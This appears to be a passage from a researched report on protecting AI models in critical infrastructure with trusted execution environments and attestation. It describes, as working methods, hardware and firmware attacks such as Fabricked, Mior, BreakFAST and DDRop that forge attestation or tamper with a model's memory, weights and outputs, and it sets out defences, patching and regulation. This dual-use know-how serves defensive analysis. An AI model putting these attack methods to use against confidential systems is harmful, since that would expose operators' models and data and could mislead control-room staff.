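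Mior reuses the idea behind Fabricked, but sends both the writes and the reads of the security processor to a device that the attacker controls, as XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains. The researchers, who used a graphics card, think that the security processor reads its values back to check them. The card can return the right values while the real table in memory stays partly blank. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the debugging and forgery attacks both worked even when AMD's chip hid encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

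| Attack | What goes wrong for the security processor | What the attacker controls | Processors tested | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Its writes disappear | Hypervisor and BIOS | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Forged attestation every time; debugging on after 1.97 attempts on average |
| BreakFAST | Its writes land on the chip's own controls | Hypervisor | EPYC 9334 (Zen 4) and 9135 (Zen 5) | 100% |
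| Staleus | It misses newer data in the caches | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and 9135 (Zen 5) | 100% |
| Mior | A graphics card answers in place of memory | Hypervisor, BIOS and an add-in device | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | All 1,000 attempts |

None of the four attacks requires physical access, and AMD accepts that the first three break the protections it promised. The BIOS requirement still matters to the grid operator because some motherboards reject firmware that their maker has not signed, which might stop a single rogue administrator from installing a modified BIOS. A cloud provider that designs its own motherboards could easily install one. Schlüter and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP does not take the motherboard's check into account. BreakFAST and Staleus are the greater danger from one dishonest employee, who would need to control only the hypervisor.

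StackWarp, another software attack, was published in January 2026. It lets a malicious host corrupt the number a processor uses to keep track of a running program's temporary data, which can make the program run the wrong instructions. AMD released microcode fixes in July and October 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). One of the researchers advised server operators to consider temporarily turning off hyperthreading, a feature that lets one core run two streams of instructions at once, for virtual machines with high integrity requirements. An AMD attestation report shows whether a virtual machine's policy permits hyperthreading, so the grid operator could refuse to release its key to a machine whose policy permits it.

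### How a fix reaches a rented server

AMD sends most fixes to server manufacturers, which build them into BIOS updates that the cloud provider then has to install, so the fixes reach the customer last. According to Schlüter and colleagues, this technology poses a unique difficulty because researchers who find a flaw have to tell the cloud providers before the customers, even though the providers are the suspected attackers.

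The schedule nevertheless worked fairly well for Fabricked (CVE-2025-54510). The researchers informed AMD in August 2025, and AMD released fixes to manufacturers between 26 November and 15 December. The public learned of the flaw in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The researchers had tested only a Zen 5 chip, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which go back to Zen 3. It also gives the lowest security version that a customer should accept in an attestation report, which is version 5 for the 9005 series.

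This minimum version is useful even though Fabricked can forge attestation, because the attack changes only the recorded measurement and old firmware still cannot sign with a newer version's key. This protection does not hold on EPYC Milan (the 7003 series), because attackers can extract the chip's underlying secret.

BreakFAST comprises two vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972. AMD (2026) rates the second at 8.5 out of 10 for severity because an attacker might use it to run code on the security processor. AMD lists the 8004, 9004 and 9005 series as affected by both flaws, and the 7003 series only by the first. Manufacturers received the fixes in the same weeks as those for Fabricked, five months before the researchers published.

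The BreakFAST fix is harder for customers to check because AMD removed the minimum attestation values from its BreakFAST notice in September 2026, so operators have no official version number to require. For the 7003 and 9005 series, the notices list the same firmware package for both attacks. A server in either series that meets the Fabricked minimum therefore probably has the BreakFAST fix too, but the operator should ask its provider to confirm this.

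AMD has also published a notice on Staleus (CVE-2025-54509). The fix for Mior is the least advanced. AMD lists new firmware for the security processor dated 12 August 2026, but planned to give manufacturers the accompanying platform firmware only in December, a month after the attack became widely known. The researchers consider Mior a separate flaw from Fabricked, so a server with the Fabricked fix may still be vulnerable. They suspect that Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips also have the flaw, but could not test them because they had no server whose BIOS they could change.

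More attacks of this kind are likely because each of the four fixes blocks only one route of attack, and untrusted software still has some control over the Infinity Fabric. The researchers write on their website that the fabric's configuration spans dozens of components whose interactions nobody can test exhaustively.

### Google's review of Intel TDX

The ETH group's results do not show that Intel's technology is safer than AMD's. Schlüter and colleagues first considered both manufacturers but gave up on Intel because its checks of the server's configuration are secret and undocumented. AMD had published much of its code, which made the flaws easier to find. Google reviewers had earlier examined the threat of a malicious BIOS to Intel's TDX and found no weakness, but they also complained about missing specifications and source code.

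Swidowski and colleagues had better access for Google's 2026 review of TDX 1.5, including documents and the TDX module's source code from Intel. They focused on changes since the first version, mainly the code for moving running virtual machines between servers and for running one virtual machine inside another. They also had a server with TDX and built tools on it to test suspected flaws. They used Google's Gemini model to help analyse the code and NotebookLM, another Google AI tool, to help search the long specifications.

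A security review of the TDX module found five vulnerabilities and a number of lesser bugs. Four of the vulnerabilities could leak the module's own memory. The most serious, CVE-2025-30513, let a malicious host turn on debugging in a virtual machine while moving it to another server. The host could then read the machine's entire decrypted state. Since a host can start such a move at any time, it could wait until a grid operator had checked the attestation report and sent its key.

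Intel has fixed all five. The review is good evidence that the module is safer than before, but not that it is free of serious flaws, since a fairly short project found one that defeated the whole protection. A customer whose virtual machine never needs to migrate can avoid the risk from migration by using attestation to require that the machine started with migration turned off.

### A compromise beneath the model

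All these attacks start below the customer's operating system. In October 2026, NVIDIA and the firmware security company Eclypsium demonstrated that a compromise at that level can alter an AI model's reasoning. Eclypsium sells tools that look for compromised firmware, so it has a commercial interest in such demonstrations. But the principle is sound, because anyone who can write to the memory a model uses can change its weights, instructions or half-finished calculations.

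A TEE should prevent this kind of tampering, since it treats the server's firmware as untrusted. Fabricked and Mior broke that protection by starting from a modified BIOS. The control room's language model would be an attractive target for an attacker who can modify the BIOS, because staff can compare a load forecast with yesterday's but would find it harder to recognise a well-written, subtly wrong explanation of why the grid needs less reserve tonight.

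### Restoring old data through the memory wires

Attackers with access to the hardware can get around isolation without finding a software bug. Encrypted server memory lacks freshness protection, which means the processor does not check that the data it reads is the latest version. An interposer, a device placed between the processor and memory, can therefore make the processor accept old data. Researchers have shown two ways to do this.

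Battering RAM, from 2025, used a board that cost about $50 to redirect memory addresses while the server was running. Two addresses could then lead to the same place in memory, and the attacker could save an encrypted block and put it back later. Intel and AMD servers check for such duplicate addresses when they start, but the board behaved normally until the check was over. Battering RAM works only on DDR4, an older type of memory. DDR5 has a different command format that blocks the redirection, so the attack did not work on servers with TDX, which use DDR5.

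DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, works on DDR5 and drops memory writes rather than redirecting them. For example, a memory location might hold a forecast of 9,500 MW that the program updates to 9,900 MW. The interposer disturbs the write command so that the memory module rejects it as faulty, then blocks the module's error signal. The processor continues as if the update had succeeded. When it next reads that location from memory, it gets the old value of 9,500 MW, correctly decrypted.

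The parts cost $159 per board when the researchers built ten, not counting labour and development. Someone can install the board in minutes, and the memory still runs at full speed, so a slowdown would not reveal the attack. The attacker also has to control the host's software, but needs physical access to the server only once and can run the rest of the attack remotely. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that an attacker could install the board before the server reached the data centre, or swap in modified memory modules during delivery.

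On Intel TDX, DDRop let an attacker's own virtual machine reach any address in the server's memory. When the hypervisor provides memory for a new page table, the TDX module first fills it with empty entries. DDRop dropped those writes, so the table kept older data that the attacker had prepared to look like valid entries. The server's integrity mode determines what the virtual machine could do with the memory it reached.

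| Result on Intel TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Read another customer's virtual machine | Yes | Not shown |
| Switch on debugging in another customer's virtual machine | Yes, with an even chance at each attempt | Not shown |
| Forge the launch measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine | Yes | Yes |

The checksums in the stronger mode detect most changes that one virtual machine makes to another's data. They do not stop an attacker from altering the records of their own virtual machine, because the hardware uses the attacker's key for both the machine and its records. The attacker can write the measurement the operator expects into those records, and the TDX module then signs a valid report for a rogue machine.

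For the grid operator, the stronger mode would protect a running forecast but not the release of the key. A rogue machine with a forged measurement could get the weights, run them in an altered program and send the control room its own forecasts. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, since earlier DDR5 interposers could only read data.

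The result on AMD was weaker. DDRop can make a virtual machine under SEV-SNP continue with old data, but the researchers report forging attestation evidence only on Intel. Old data could still do harm, for example if it were an evening forecast from before a cold front arrived. The attacker could only use values that the memory had already held, and could not, for instance, subtract 100 MW from the current one.

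Neither company can add freshness with an ordinary update. According to The Hacker News (2025), the Battering RAM researchers concluded that defending against the attack would require fundamentally redesigning memory encryption.

The companies exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, but that only partly explains why they don't always issue fixes for them. In another case, an attacker with physical access might have been able to run code on AMD's security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls that attack out of scope too, yet AMD issued fixes as an additional layer of defence, which it could do because the weakness was in firmware.

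### Who could lower the evening forecast

Suppose an attacker wants to lower the grid operator's forecast by 100 MW on one cold evening, a change small enough to pass as an ordinary error. The operator uses a strict key-release policy and checks its measurements at every start.

| Attacker | Method | Would attestation reveal it? | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator who can edit stored files | Change the program before launch | Yes, because the measurement differs | The strict policy itself |
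| Administrator who controls the hypervisor of an AMD server without the 2025 fixes | Change memory after launch, or forge the measurement | Only through the old firmware version | Fixes, and a minimum version in the policy |
| Provider that controls hypervisor and BIOS | Mior, until the fix is in place | No | The fix, or a different provider |
| Technician working with someone who controls the host | DDRop | No | Locked racks and inspected hardware |
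| Outsider who falsifies the weather feed | Leave the server alone and mislead the model | No | Several weather services |

Patching makes the largest difference to the second row. Once the provider has installed the fixes and the operator has raised its minimum version, an administrator who controls only the hypervisor can no longer use BreakFAST, and one who can also modify the BIOS can no longer use Fabricked. The operator should also ask about Staleus and StackWarp, and about CVE-2025-30513 if the server has an Intel processor. None of these patches affects DDRop.

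Locked racks do nothing against network attacks, but they stop most people from installing an interposer, and cameras or a two-person rule make it riskier for the rest. The provider also has to inspect memory modules on arrival, since a lock does not help if a module arrives with an interposer already attached. None of these measures prevents a diversion attack from a server in the attacker's own building, where DDRop can forge the measurement, so the operator still has to check which server it has reached.

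The operator can also check the forecast itself by repeating the calculation on its own premises. Its load model is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, so the operator could keep a copy and save the inputs before sending them to the cloud. As with a second rented server, a mismatch would alert staff to a problem. This check works against any tampering with the rented server that changes the forecast, including unpublished attacks.

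If the operator repeats a random tenth of the forecasts, the chance of catching an attacker who altered 20 of them is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%, but the chance of catching one who altered a single forecast is only 10%. The operator would do better to repeat every forecast when reserve is short. With a new forecast every five minutes, that means 36 calculations for a three-hour evening peak. The language model is harder to check this way, because it needs a GPU and may word its answer differently each time.

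## Sabotage: what happens when the protected system stops

An attacker who cannot read or alter the evening forecast may still be able to stop it from arriving. No TEE guarantees availability, meaning that a service works when people need it. The hypervisor decides how much processor time and memory each virtual machine gets, and the provider's staff control the power and the network. Intel writes in its white paper on TDX that protecting a virtual machine against denial of service by the hypervisor "is not a security objective". Singh lists availability among the things that AMD's SEV-SNP does not protect. NVIDIA warns users of confidential containers that whoever runs the infrastructure can terminate a workload or refuse to schedule it.

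Chip makers could not easily guarantee that a protected system will keep running. A provider has to be able to shut down a server for repair or remove a customer who has stopped paying, and a processor cannot supply its own electricity. Swidowski and colleagues note in their review of TDX that the host can deny the protected machine the resources it needs.

A saboteur can disrupt the protected system while leaving the server on. If the hypervisor gave the grid operator's virtual machine a tenth of its usual processor time, a forecast that normally takes one minute would take ten, and staff might blame ordinary congestion. The host can also discard messages it cannot read. If meter readings from each region arrive over a separate connection, a rogue administrator could block those from the coldest region, and a program that added up whatever it received would forecast too little demand. The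 program therefore has to treat missing readings as an error.

Protection against tampering can cause an outage too. In TDX's cryptographic integrity mode, a virtual machine that reads altered memory stops permanently, while others on the server keep running. Stopping is better than using a corrupted forecast, but it gives anyone who can disturb the memory wires an easy way to shut down the service.

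### When attestation causes the outage

A virtual machine that already has its key can usually keep working if attestation fails, but if it restarts, it needs the key again and may not be able to get it.

| Cause | Why the key broker refuses | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable verifier | No result arrives | A second verifier, on the operator's premises |
| Expired certificate | The verifier can no longer confirm who signed the report | Alerts several weeks before the expiry date |
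| Retired firmware version | The operator raised the minimum before the provider updated the server | Ask the provider which version is running first |
| Approved hash not updated | The new kernel or program has a different measurement | Approve the new hash before installing the update |

A small failure can stop attestation for every virtual machine on a server. Phala Network's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025) describes an outage at Phala, which runs confidential virtual machines. The Intel service that turns TDX reports into signed quotes has to run on the same server as the virtual machines, and on this server it failed after a network problem. For 201 minutes, no virtual machine on the server could obtain attestation and no new one could start. Phala had no alarm for this service and learned of the failure from a customer, 71 minutes after the first error. Restarting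 the service fixed it.

Cloud providers have built similar dependencies into their systems. Microsoft automatically checks Azure's AMD-based confidential virtual machines as they start. According to a Microsoft troubleshooting guide, the company's attestation service can also reject SGX evidence from a genuine machine because a cache supplied invalid data about the platform.

Software updates are another risk, partly because fewer people use confidential virtual machines and test updates on them. After one routine kernel update, Ubuntu found that confidential virtual machines on Azure crashed when they restarted, though it believed ordinary ones were unaffected. Ubuntu issued a corrected kernel, which machines with automatic updates installed. An operator whose policy listed the old kernel's hash would have had to approve the new hash before the next restart.

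In June 2025, some of Azure's newest virtual machines could not start or reboot if they used "trusted launch", which relies on a virtual TPM to record how the machine boots. *How to start my Windows VM after Failed to start* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's notice to customers, which lists 14 affected regions and advises customers to disable the virtual TPM, which removes this protection, and restart. Microsoft's support staff, answering a question from Eberhart (2025) in *Windows Standard E2ads v6 Update Loop Issue*, blamed a firmware misconfiguration that had corrupted TPM-related files. The permanent fix came on 16 June, nine days after the failures began. A customer whose key broker required evidence from the virtual TPM could not have used the workaround without also relaxing that requirement.

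Restarts also tend to come at bad times. Microsoft's *Azure status history* reports that a transformer fault cut mains power to an Azure data centre in the western United States, and that confidential virtual machines there failed to start because the storage they needed was disrupted. A grid operator could face a worse version after a large blackout. It would need forecasts to reconnect customers in the right order, but the forecasting server could not get its key until the network and the verifier had power again.

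### Stopping or carrying on

When attestation fails, the operator can stop using the system until someone finds the cause (failing closed) or keep using it without the check (failing open). It is a mistake to stop if a certificate has merely expired, or to continue if someone has replaced the software.

Suppose the control room has a simpler forecast to fall back on. It is less accurate, so the operator buys an extra 100 MW of reserve for four hours. At $25 per megawatt per hour, this costs $10,000. If the operator instead trusts an altered forecast on an evening with no spare capacity, it may have to cut off 100 MW of demand for an hour. If each megawatt-hour that customers do not receive costs them $10,000, the damage is $1 million. Let p be the probability that an attack caused the attestation failure. Stopping is cheaper on average if

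p × $1,000,000 > $10,000

or whenever p is above 1%. Without the fallback, the operator might need ten times as much extra reserve, and stopping would be cheaper only if p were above 10%. The prices are invented, but they show why a cheap fallback makes it easier to take attestation failures seriously.

An attacker who controls the host can imitate a harmless cause of failure, and staff may then be tempted to carry on. If the key broker released the key whenever the verifier was unreachable, the attacker could defeat attestation by blocking the connection to the verifier. The broker should therefore always refuse a server that it cannot check, even if the operator loses one evening's forecast, because the operator cannot take back stolen weights.

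A server that passed the check at start-up and later fails to produce a new report is less dangerous because it already has the key. The operator could keep using its forecasts for a few hours while checking each one against a calculation run on the operator's own site. If a report arrives with the wrong measurement, staff should stop using the server at once, since a lost connection would not cause that.

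The choice is different for a model that controls equipment. A water plant might run its chlorine-dosing model in a confidential virtual machine on site. If attestation fails and the pump stops, untreated water may reach customers. If the pump keeps its last setting, the dose will be wrong as soon as the quality of the incoming water changes. Failing closed should therefore mean handing the pump to a conventional controller or an operator, which is how K-water's plants ran before they used AI. Manual dosing responds more slowly but keeps the water treated.

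| System | Cost of stopping after a false alarm | Cost of carrying on during an attack | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecast | Extra reserve, or a risk of shortage if there is no fallback | Power cuts on an evening with little reserve | Use the fallback forecast |
| Control room's language model | Staff work without its explanations | Misleading advice and exposed prompts | Stop |
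| Chlorine dosing | Slower response to changes in the water | Any dose that the plant's fixed limits allow | Switch to conventional control |

### Equipment that has to work when cut off

Strict attestation policies are harder to follow in industrial plants, because pumps and breakers can stay in service for decades and plants often install patches only during planned maintenance. A cloud customer can require new firmware within weeks of a fix. If a plant had the same rule and a controller wasn't due for maintenance for ten months, it would have to shut the controller down or make an exception. The exception will often be the right choice. At a water plant, for example, keeping the water safe matters more than keeping a dosing model secret.

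*From Standard to Practice*, by Heinl, Pursche and colleagues, examines what ISA/IEC 62443, a widely used series of security standards for industrial control systems, requires of certificate services. If such a service fails, it must not interrupt or significantly delay essential communication. Each section of the network should also keep working when cut off from the others, so it may need its own way to issue and revoke certificates. Attestation depends on certificates, so a plant could reasonably apply the same rules to it, which would rule out relying on a verifier on the internet.

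Governments now want operators to prepare for long periods without outside connections. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages them to prepare to isolate vital systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. In May 2026, CISA started a non-binding initiative of the same name. It tells operators to plan for a crisis in which telecommunications, the internet and vendors may all be unreliable, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026).

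In July, the Australian Signals Directorate published more detailed advice, *CI Fortify* (2026), jointly with CISA and other agencies. It advises operators to remove dependencies between their operational technology and less vital systems, including shared hypervisors, certificate services and time sources. A verifier relies on certificate services and time sources to check signatures and expiry dates. An attested model that has to run in isolation therefore needs a verifier, approved hashes and a reliable clock on site, and certificates that will outlast the isolation or that staff can renew there.

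The agencies illustrate the process with a fictional electricity transmission company that isolates itself in five steps. It cuts off remote workers, then remote access from its own offices, then all links between operational technology and other systems. It then drops the less important links to neighbouring grids, and finally every outside connection. A control room that received its forecast from a rented server would probably lose the forecast at the third step, however well a TEE protected that server. The agencies also warn that isolated systems fall behind on patches. If a plant reconnects after three months, its firmware might be older than the minimum version its own attestation policy accepts.

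### What CISA and its partners ask of operators

The main official advice on AI in operational technology is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies. The 25-page guidance is voluntary and does not mention TEEs or attestation. The agencies ask for encryption, access controls and logs, but they focus mainly on what happens when the AI is wrong or stops working.

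The agencies want people involved in critical decisions and advise against letting AI control equipment without a human in the loop. Problems can escalate before staff notice them, so a model that changes control settings should have points where a person can intervene. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. The grid operator's design broadly fits this advice because its staff issue every order, while K-water's automated dosing would need stronger safeguards.

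Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies tell operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be before they make that switch, and to cover AI failures in their incident response plans and safety procedures. Staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they would need if it failed, so the agencies suggest training them to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or voltage reading. They also prefer designs that push data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network.

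Operators should demand several things from vendors:

- a list of the software components in a product, and details of where its AI models come from and run
- a warning if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- the ability to run on the operator's premises or without a constant internet connection
- control over when AI features are on or off
- clear limits on how the vendor may use operational data

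Attestation could support the first of these demands by showing that the model on a server is the one the vendor listed, but it would contribute little to the others. The agencies do not explain why they left attestation out, so the omission is not evidence that they reject it. But an operator could follow all their advice without using a TEE, and using one would still leave nearly all of that advice to carry out.

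### Defences that do cover sabotage

The most dependable protection for equipment is a safety system that does not use the AI. At the water plant, a simple switch could stop the dosing pump when chlorine rises above 3 milligrams per litre. The switch needs its own chlorine sensor, because otherwise an attacker who falsified the model's readings would also falsify the switch's. Power grids have protective relays, which disconnect a line when the current is dangerously high, whatever the dispatch plan. These devices prevent injuries and damage by shutting equipment down, so they do not keep the service running. The water plant would still need enough treated water in storage to last until staff had corrected the dose.

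Limits on commands can stop many attacks before the safety system has to act. Suppose the pump's controller accepts only doses between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre and lets the model change the dose by at most 0.1 every five minutes. An attacker who took over the model when the dose was 1 milligram per litre would need ten steps to reach the upper limit, with 45 minutes between the first and last. That gives staff time to see the trend and take control. The limits have to be in the controller because an attacker who had taken over the AI server could change any limits stored on the server.

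The grid operator mainly needs a forecast that does not depend on the rented server. Even a very simple one helps. If yesterday's peak was 9,600 MW, tonight will be three degrees colder, and each degree of cold adds about 100 MW, staff can plan for 9,900 MW with a pocket calculator. They would hold more reserve than usual because the estimate is rough. Using this method on one ordinary evening a month would keep them in practice and show how large its errors are.

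Renting servers at a second site protects against a fire or a local power failure, but not against faults that affect the whole provider. In February 2026, a misconfiguration at Microsoft left customers unable to deploy or scale virtual machines in several Azure regions. A related problem then hit the service that lets programs log in to other Azure services. Singal (2026), in *Azure outage disrupts VMs and identity services for over 10 hours*, reports that the problems were not fully resolved until the next morning. A second provider would have helped, although CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* describes how Amazon Web Services and Azure had earlier suffered major outages in consecutive weeks.

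If two providers are each unavailable for about 9 hours a year, or 0.1% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for only about 32 seconds a year. But their failures are related if both servers depend on the same key broker. If the broker fails for four hours while both servers are restarting, neither can produce a forecast. The operator therefore needs a second broker at another site, and should update the two servers on different days so that one faulty update or missing hash cannot stop both.

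## Existing rules and proposals to require the technology

The grid operator in the example chose all its precautions voluntarily. No general law anywhere appears to require AI in critical infrastructure to run in a TEE or to prove through attestation what software it uses. The closest is a German rule for health data, which applies whether or not the software is AI. Most other measures leave the choice of technology to the operator, have no legal force, or concern AI chips and data centres in general.

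| Measure | Force | What it covers | TEE or attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's rules for its health network | Binding | Services that process readable patient data, such as electronic records | Both required |
| China's graded protection standard | Binding scheme with an optional clause | Computer systems of all kinds, with stricter levels for important ones | Start-up checks from a root of trust are optional |
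| EU financial rules (DORA) | Binding | Banks, insurers and other financial companies | One of several ways to comply |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Binding through national laws | Energy, water, health and other essential services | Not named |
| EU AI Act | Binding, in stages | High-risk AI, including some used in power and water supply | Not named |
| France's SecNumCloud standard | Condition of purchase for some state data | Cloud services | A TEE alone does not meet its rules on foreign law |
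| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | Condition of purchase | AI that the Pentagon buys | Left to a later framework |
| ANSSI's position paper | Guidance | Cloud customers and providers | Recommended as an extra layer |
| NIST's draft on key release | Guidance | Organisations that run AI models on rented servers | Shown in a worked example |
| CISA's principles for operational technology | Guidance | AI in industrial systems | Not mentioned |
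| Britain's call for information | Early inquiry | AI infrastructure in general | Among the research topics |
| US Chip Security Act | Proposal | Exported AI chips | Would require proof of location |

### Germany's patient records

German doctors, pharmacies, hospitals and health insurers exchange patient data over a national network, the Telematikinfrastruktur. Federal law makes gematik responsible for building it. According to gematik's *Wir sorgen für die Sicherheit der Gesundheitsdaten* (2025), about 74 million people with public health insurance use the network, along with 1,874 hospitals and 17,288 pharmacies. Each insured person gets an electronic patient record unless they object.

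The companies that run the record systems need to do more than store encrypted files, because their software has to read the data, for instance to compile a list of a patient's medicines. The software must therefore process the data in a *vertrauenswürdige Ausführungsumgebung* (VAU), German for "trusted execution environment". gematik's definition of the VAU requires that nobody be able to reach the data inside it, including the operator's employees with the highest access rights. Kurtze (2025), on gematik's developer blog, describes the aim more narrowly as keeping the data from "individual employees of the operator". Both descriptions cover a rogue administrator, but only the first clearly covers a decision by the whole company to access the data.

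When a doctor saves a letter in a patient's record, it travels through a TLS connection and, inside that, a second encrypted channel that ends in the VAU. The second channel keeps the letter from the operator's staff, who control the servers where the TLS connection ends. The VAU then asks a hardware security module (HSM) for the patient's key. If the HSM confirms that the doctor has permission to use the record, it computes the key from the patient's insurance number and a secret that it stores:

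patient's key = f(secret, insurance number)

Here f is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse to find the secret. The VAU encrypts the letter, stores it and deletes the key. Since the HSM can compute the key again when needed, there is no database of 74 million keys for a thief to copy. But anyone who extracted the HSM's secret could compute every key in that record system, so gematik takes part in loading the secrets, and nobody can load them alone.

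The HSM also checks attestation. gematik's *Grobkonzept ePA für alle*, a public draft from December 2023, describes how gematik and the operator together tell the HSM which VAU software and hardware are approved. Each VAU must attest its software and hardware when it starts, and the HSM refuses access to the keys unless it recognises both. The draft allows access "nur durch eine attestierte VAU" (only by an attested VAU).

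The grid operator's key broker works similarly, except that the operator approves its own software. In the German system, a health-record company cannot approve a new version without gematik, much as Bicakci proposed for public agencies.

ANSSI considered a similar arrangement, in which an HSM outside the cloud provider's control would check a confidential virtual machine's attestation before releasing a key. In October 2025 it knew of no HSM that could do this. gematik's July 2025 white paper, however, describes an HSM with special firmware that admits only intact VAUs. Both accounts can be true if the German firmware was built for one national system and nothing comparable was sold commercially. A utility that wanted the same design might have to commission it.

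The draft also sets the goal that even someone with physical access to the VAU's hardware must be unable to extract or alter the data. A TEE alone cannot meet this goal because of the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks, which researchers published after gematik wrote the draft. An operator would also need protection such as locked and monitored server cabinets.

### Who has to comply, and who checks

The rule applies to the companies that run central services, so a doctor's surgery does not need a TEE for its own computers. Many surgeries connect to the network through a Konnektor, a secure device on their premises. They can instead use a TI-Gateway, where a company runs virtual Konnektors for many surgeries in a data centre. The virtual Konnektors must run in a VAU because the company's staff could otherwise see the data. The version history of gematik's cryptography specification also lists a VAU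 protocol for electronic prescriptions.

No component or service may be used in the network until gematik has approved it. For technical components such as cards, the evidence can be a security evaluation by BSI. For central services, an expert report can take its place. gematik's *Bestätigung Betreiber ePA-Aktensystem* (2026) sets out the procedure for a company that operates a record system on behalf of an approved provider:

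1. gematik approves the record system itself as a product.
2. The operator obtains confirmation of a security report on its operations.
3. gematik audits the operator's processes and checks its operating manual.
4. gematik confirms the operator in a formal administrative decision, which the provider can use in its own application for approval.

If gematik finds faults, the operator can correct them and request another test within four weeks. The operator must also report changes to its buildings or procedures that could affect the results. Once the service is running, providers must report security incidents and regularly inform gematik about their level of protection, and gematik can order an on-site inspection. If gematik suspects that an operator no longer complies, it can demand a written explanation or new evidence, and it can withdraw the confirmation if the suspicion proves correct.

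These checks complement attestation, because the HSM can verify at every start that a program is approved, but an auditor has to check whether the building is secure and whether staff follow the manual. Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute, reviewed the patient record's design in 2024 and found that its basic architecture protects against many potential threats. The institute also found some specific weaknesses, which led to new requirements in the specifications. A few of its findings concerned matters outside gematik's authority.

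The rules do not single out AI, but they cover all processing of readable data inside the record system, so an AI program that read patient data there would have to run in the VAU. A full-text search of the records is due to reach surgeries nationwide from early 2027, according to KVB FORUM (2026), a magazine for doctors in Bavaria. It would also have to run in the VAU, whether or not it used AI. But data leaves the protected system when a hospital downloads a patient's documents and gives them to its own diagnostic model, or when the record system sends pseudonymised data to a national research centre.

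Germany intends to keep using the approach. *TI 2.0*, from the certificate company D-Trust, lists "Healthcare Confidential Computing" among the key concepts for the network's next generation.

### China's optional check

China's Cybersecurity Law requires organisations that run computer networks to protect them under a graded scheme, which assigns higher levels and stricter controls to systems whose failure would do more harm. The national standard GB/T 22239-2019 sets out the basic requirements for four levels. For each level, it describes checks that start from a root of trust.

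| Level | What the system checks | What happens with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boot program and system programs | An alarm if a check fails |
| 2 | Also important settings and applications | Also a record sent to a security management centre |
| 3 | Also applications at key points while they run | As at level 2 |
| 4 | Applications at every stage of running | Also analysed together with other events |

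This clause makes hardware-rooted verification optional for important systems, because it begins with *kě* (可), "may", while most of the standard's other requirements use *yīng* (应), "shall". A power company can therefore meet the wording without these checks, although an assessor or a sector regulator might still expect them.

The clause covers less than remote attestation. The results go to a security management centre, which the organisation normally runs itself, and the clause does not provide for a remote customer to check a rented server before sending it a key. It also does not require encrypted memory. The runtime checks at levels 3 and 4, however, go beyond a launch measurement and could reveal some changes to a forecasting program after it has started.

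### What European law asks for data in use

Companies that sell confidential computing often present European law as a reason to buy it. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) writes that regulatory enforcement increasingly drives adoption and names DORA, the AI Act and British data protection law as examples, but it cites no provision of any of them. These laws differ greatly in how well they support the claim.

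The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies in the EU since 17 January 2025. Article 9 requires them to maintain high standards of confidentiality and integrity for data "whether at rest, in use or in transit". Under article 6 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which sets out the details, a company's encryption policy must contain rules for "the encryption of data in use, where necessary". If such encryption is not possible, the company must process the data in "a separated and protected environment", or take equivalent measures.

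The law requires a bank to consider protecting data in use, and to do so where its risk assessment shows a need. A confidential virtual machine is an obvious way to comply, but a bank could also argue that a dedicated server in its own locked room is a separated and protected environment, or that other controls are equivalent. The regulation does not mention attestation, so a bank that switched on memory encryption but never checked an attestation report could still claim to comply.

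NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, would apply to a European grid operator. National governments had to put it into law by 17 October 2024. Article 21 requires essential services to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. The required measures include policies on cryptography "and, where appropriate, encryption", but the article does not distinguish data in use from stored data. A regulator could decide that a particular operator needs a TEE, but the directive's text does not require one.

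The AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A component qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. A model that sets a water plant's chlorine dose could well qualify. A grid operator's load forecast is a harder case, because staff make the decisions and the forecast does not itself protect anyone.

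Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to change how they behave. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must address poisoned training data, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. A TEE helps protect confidentiality but does little about the other two. These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

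None of the three laws mentions TEEs. DORA comes closest to requiring protection of data in use, but it applies only to finance. The two laws that cover power and water are worded much more generally.

### France's advice: switch it on, but do not rely on it

ANSSI's position paper is guidance for customers and providers. In it, ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is "not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system" and does not satisfy section 19.6 of SecNumCloud. French government policy allows particularly sensitive state data in a commercial cloud only if the service meets SecNumCloud or a European equivalent, so a provider subject to American law cannot qualify just by offering TEEs.

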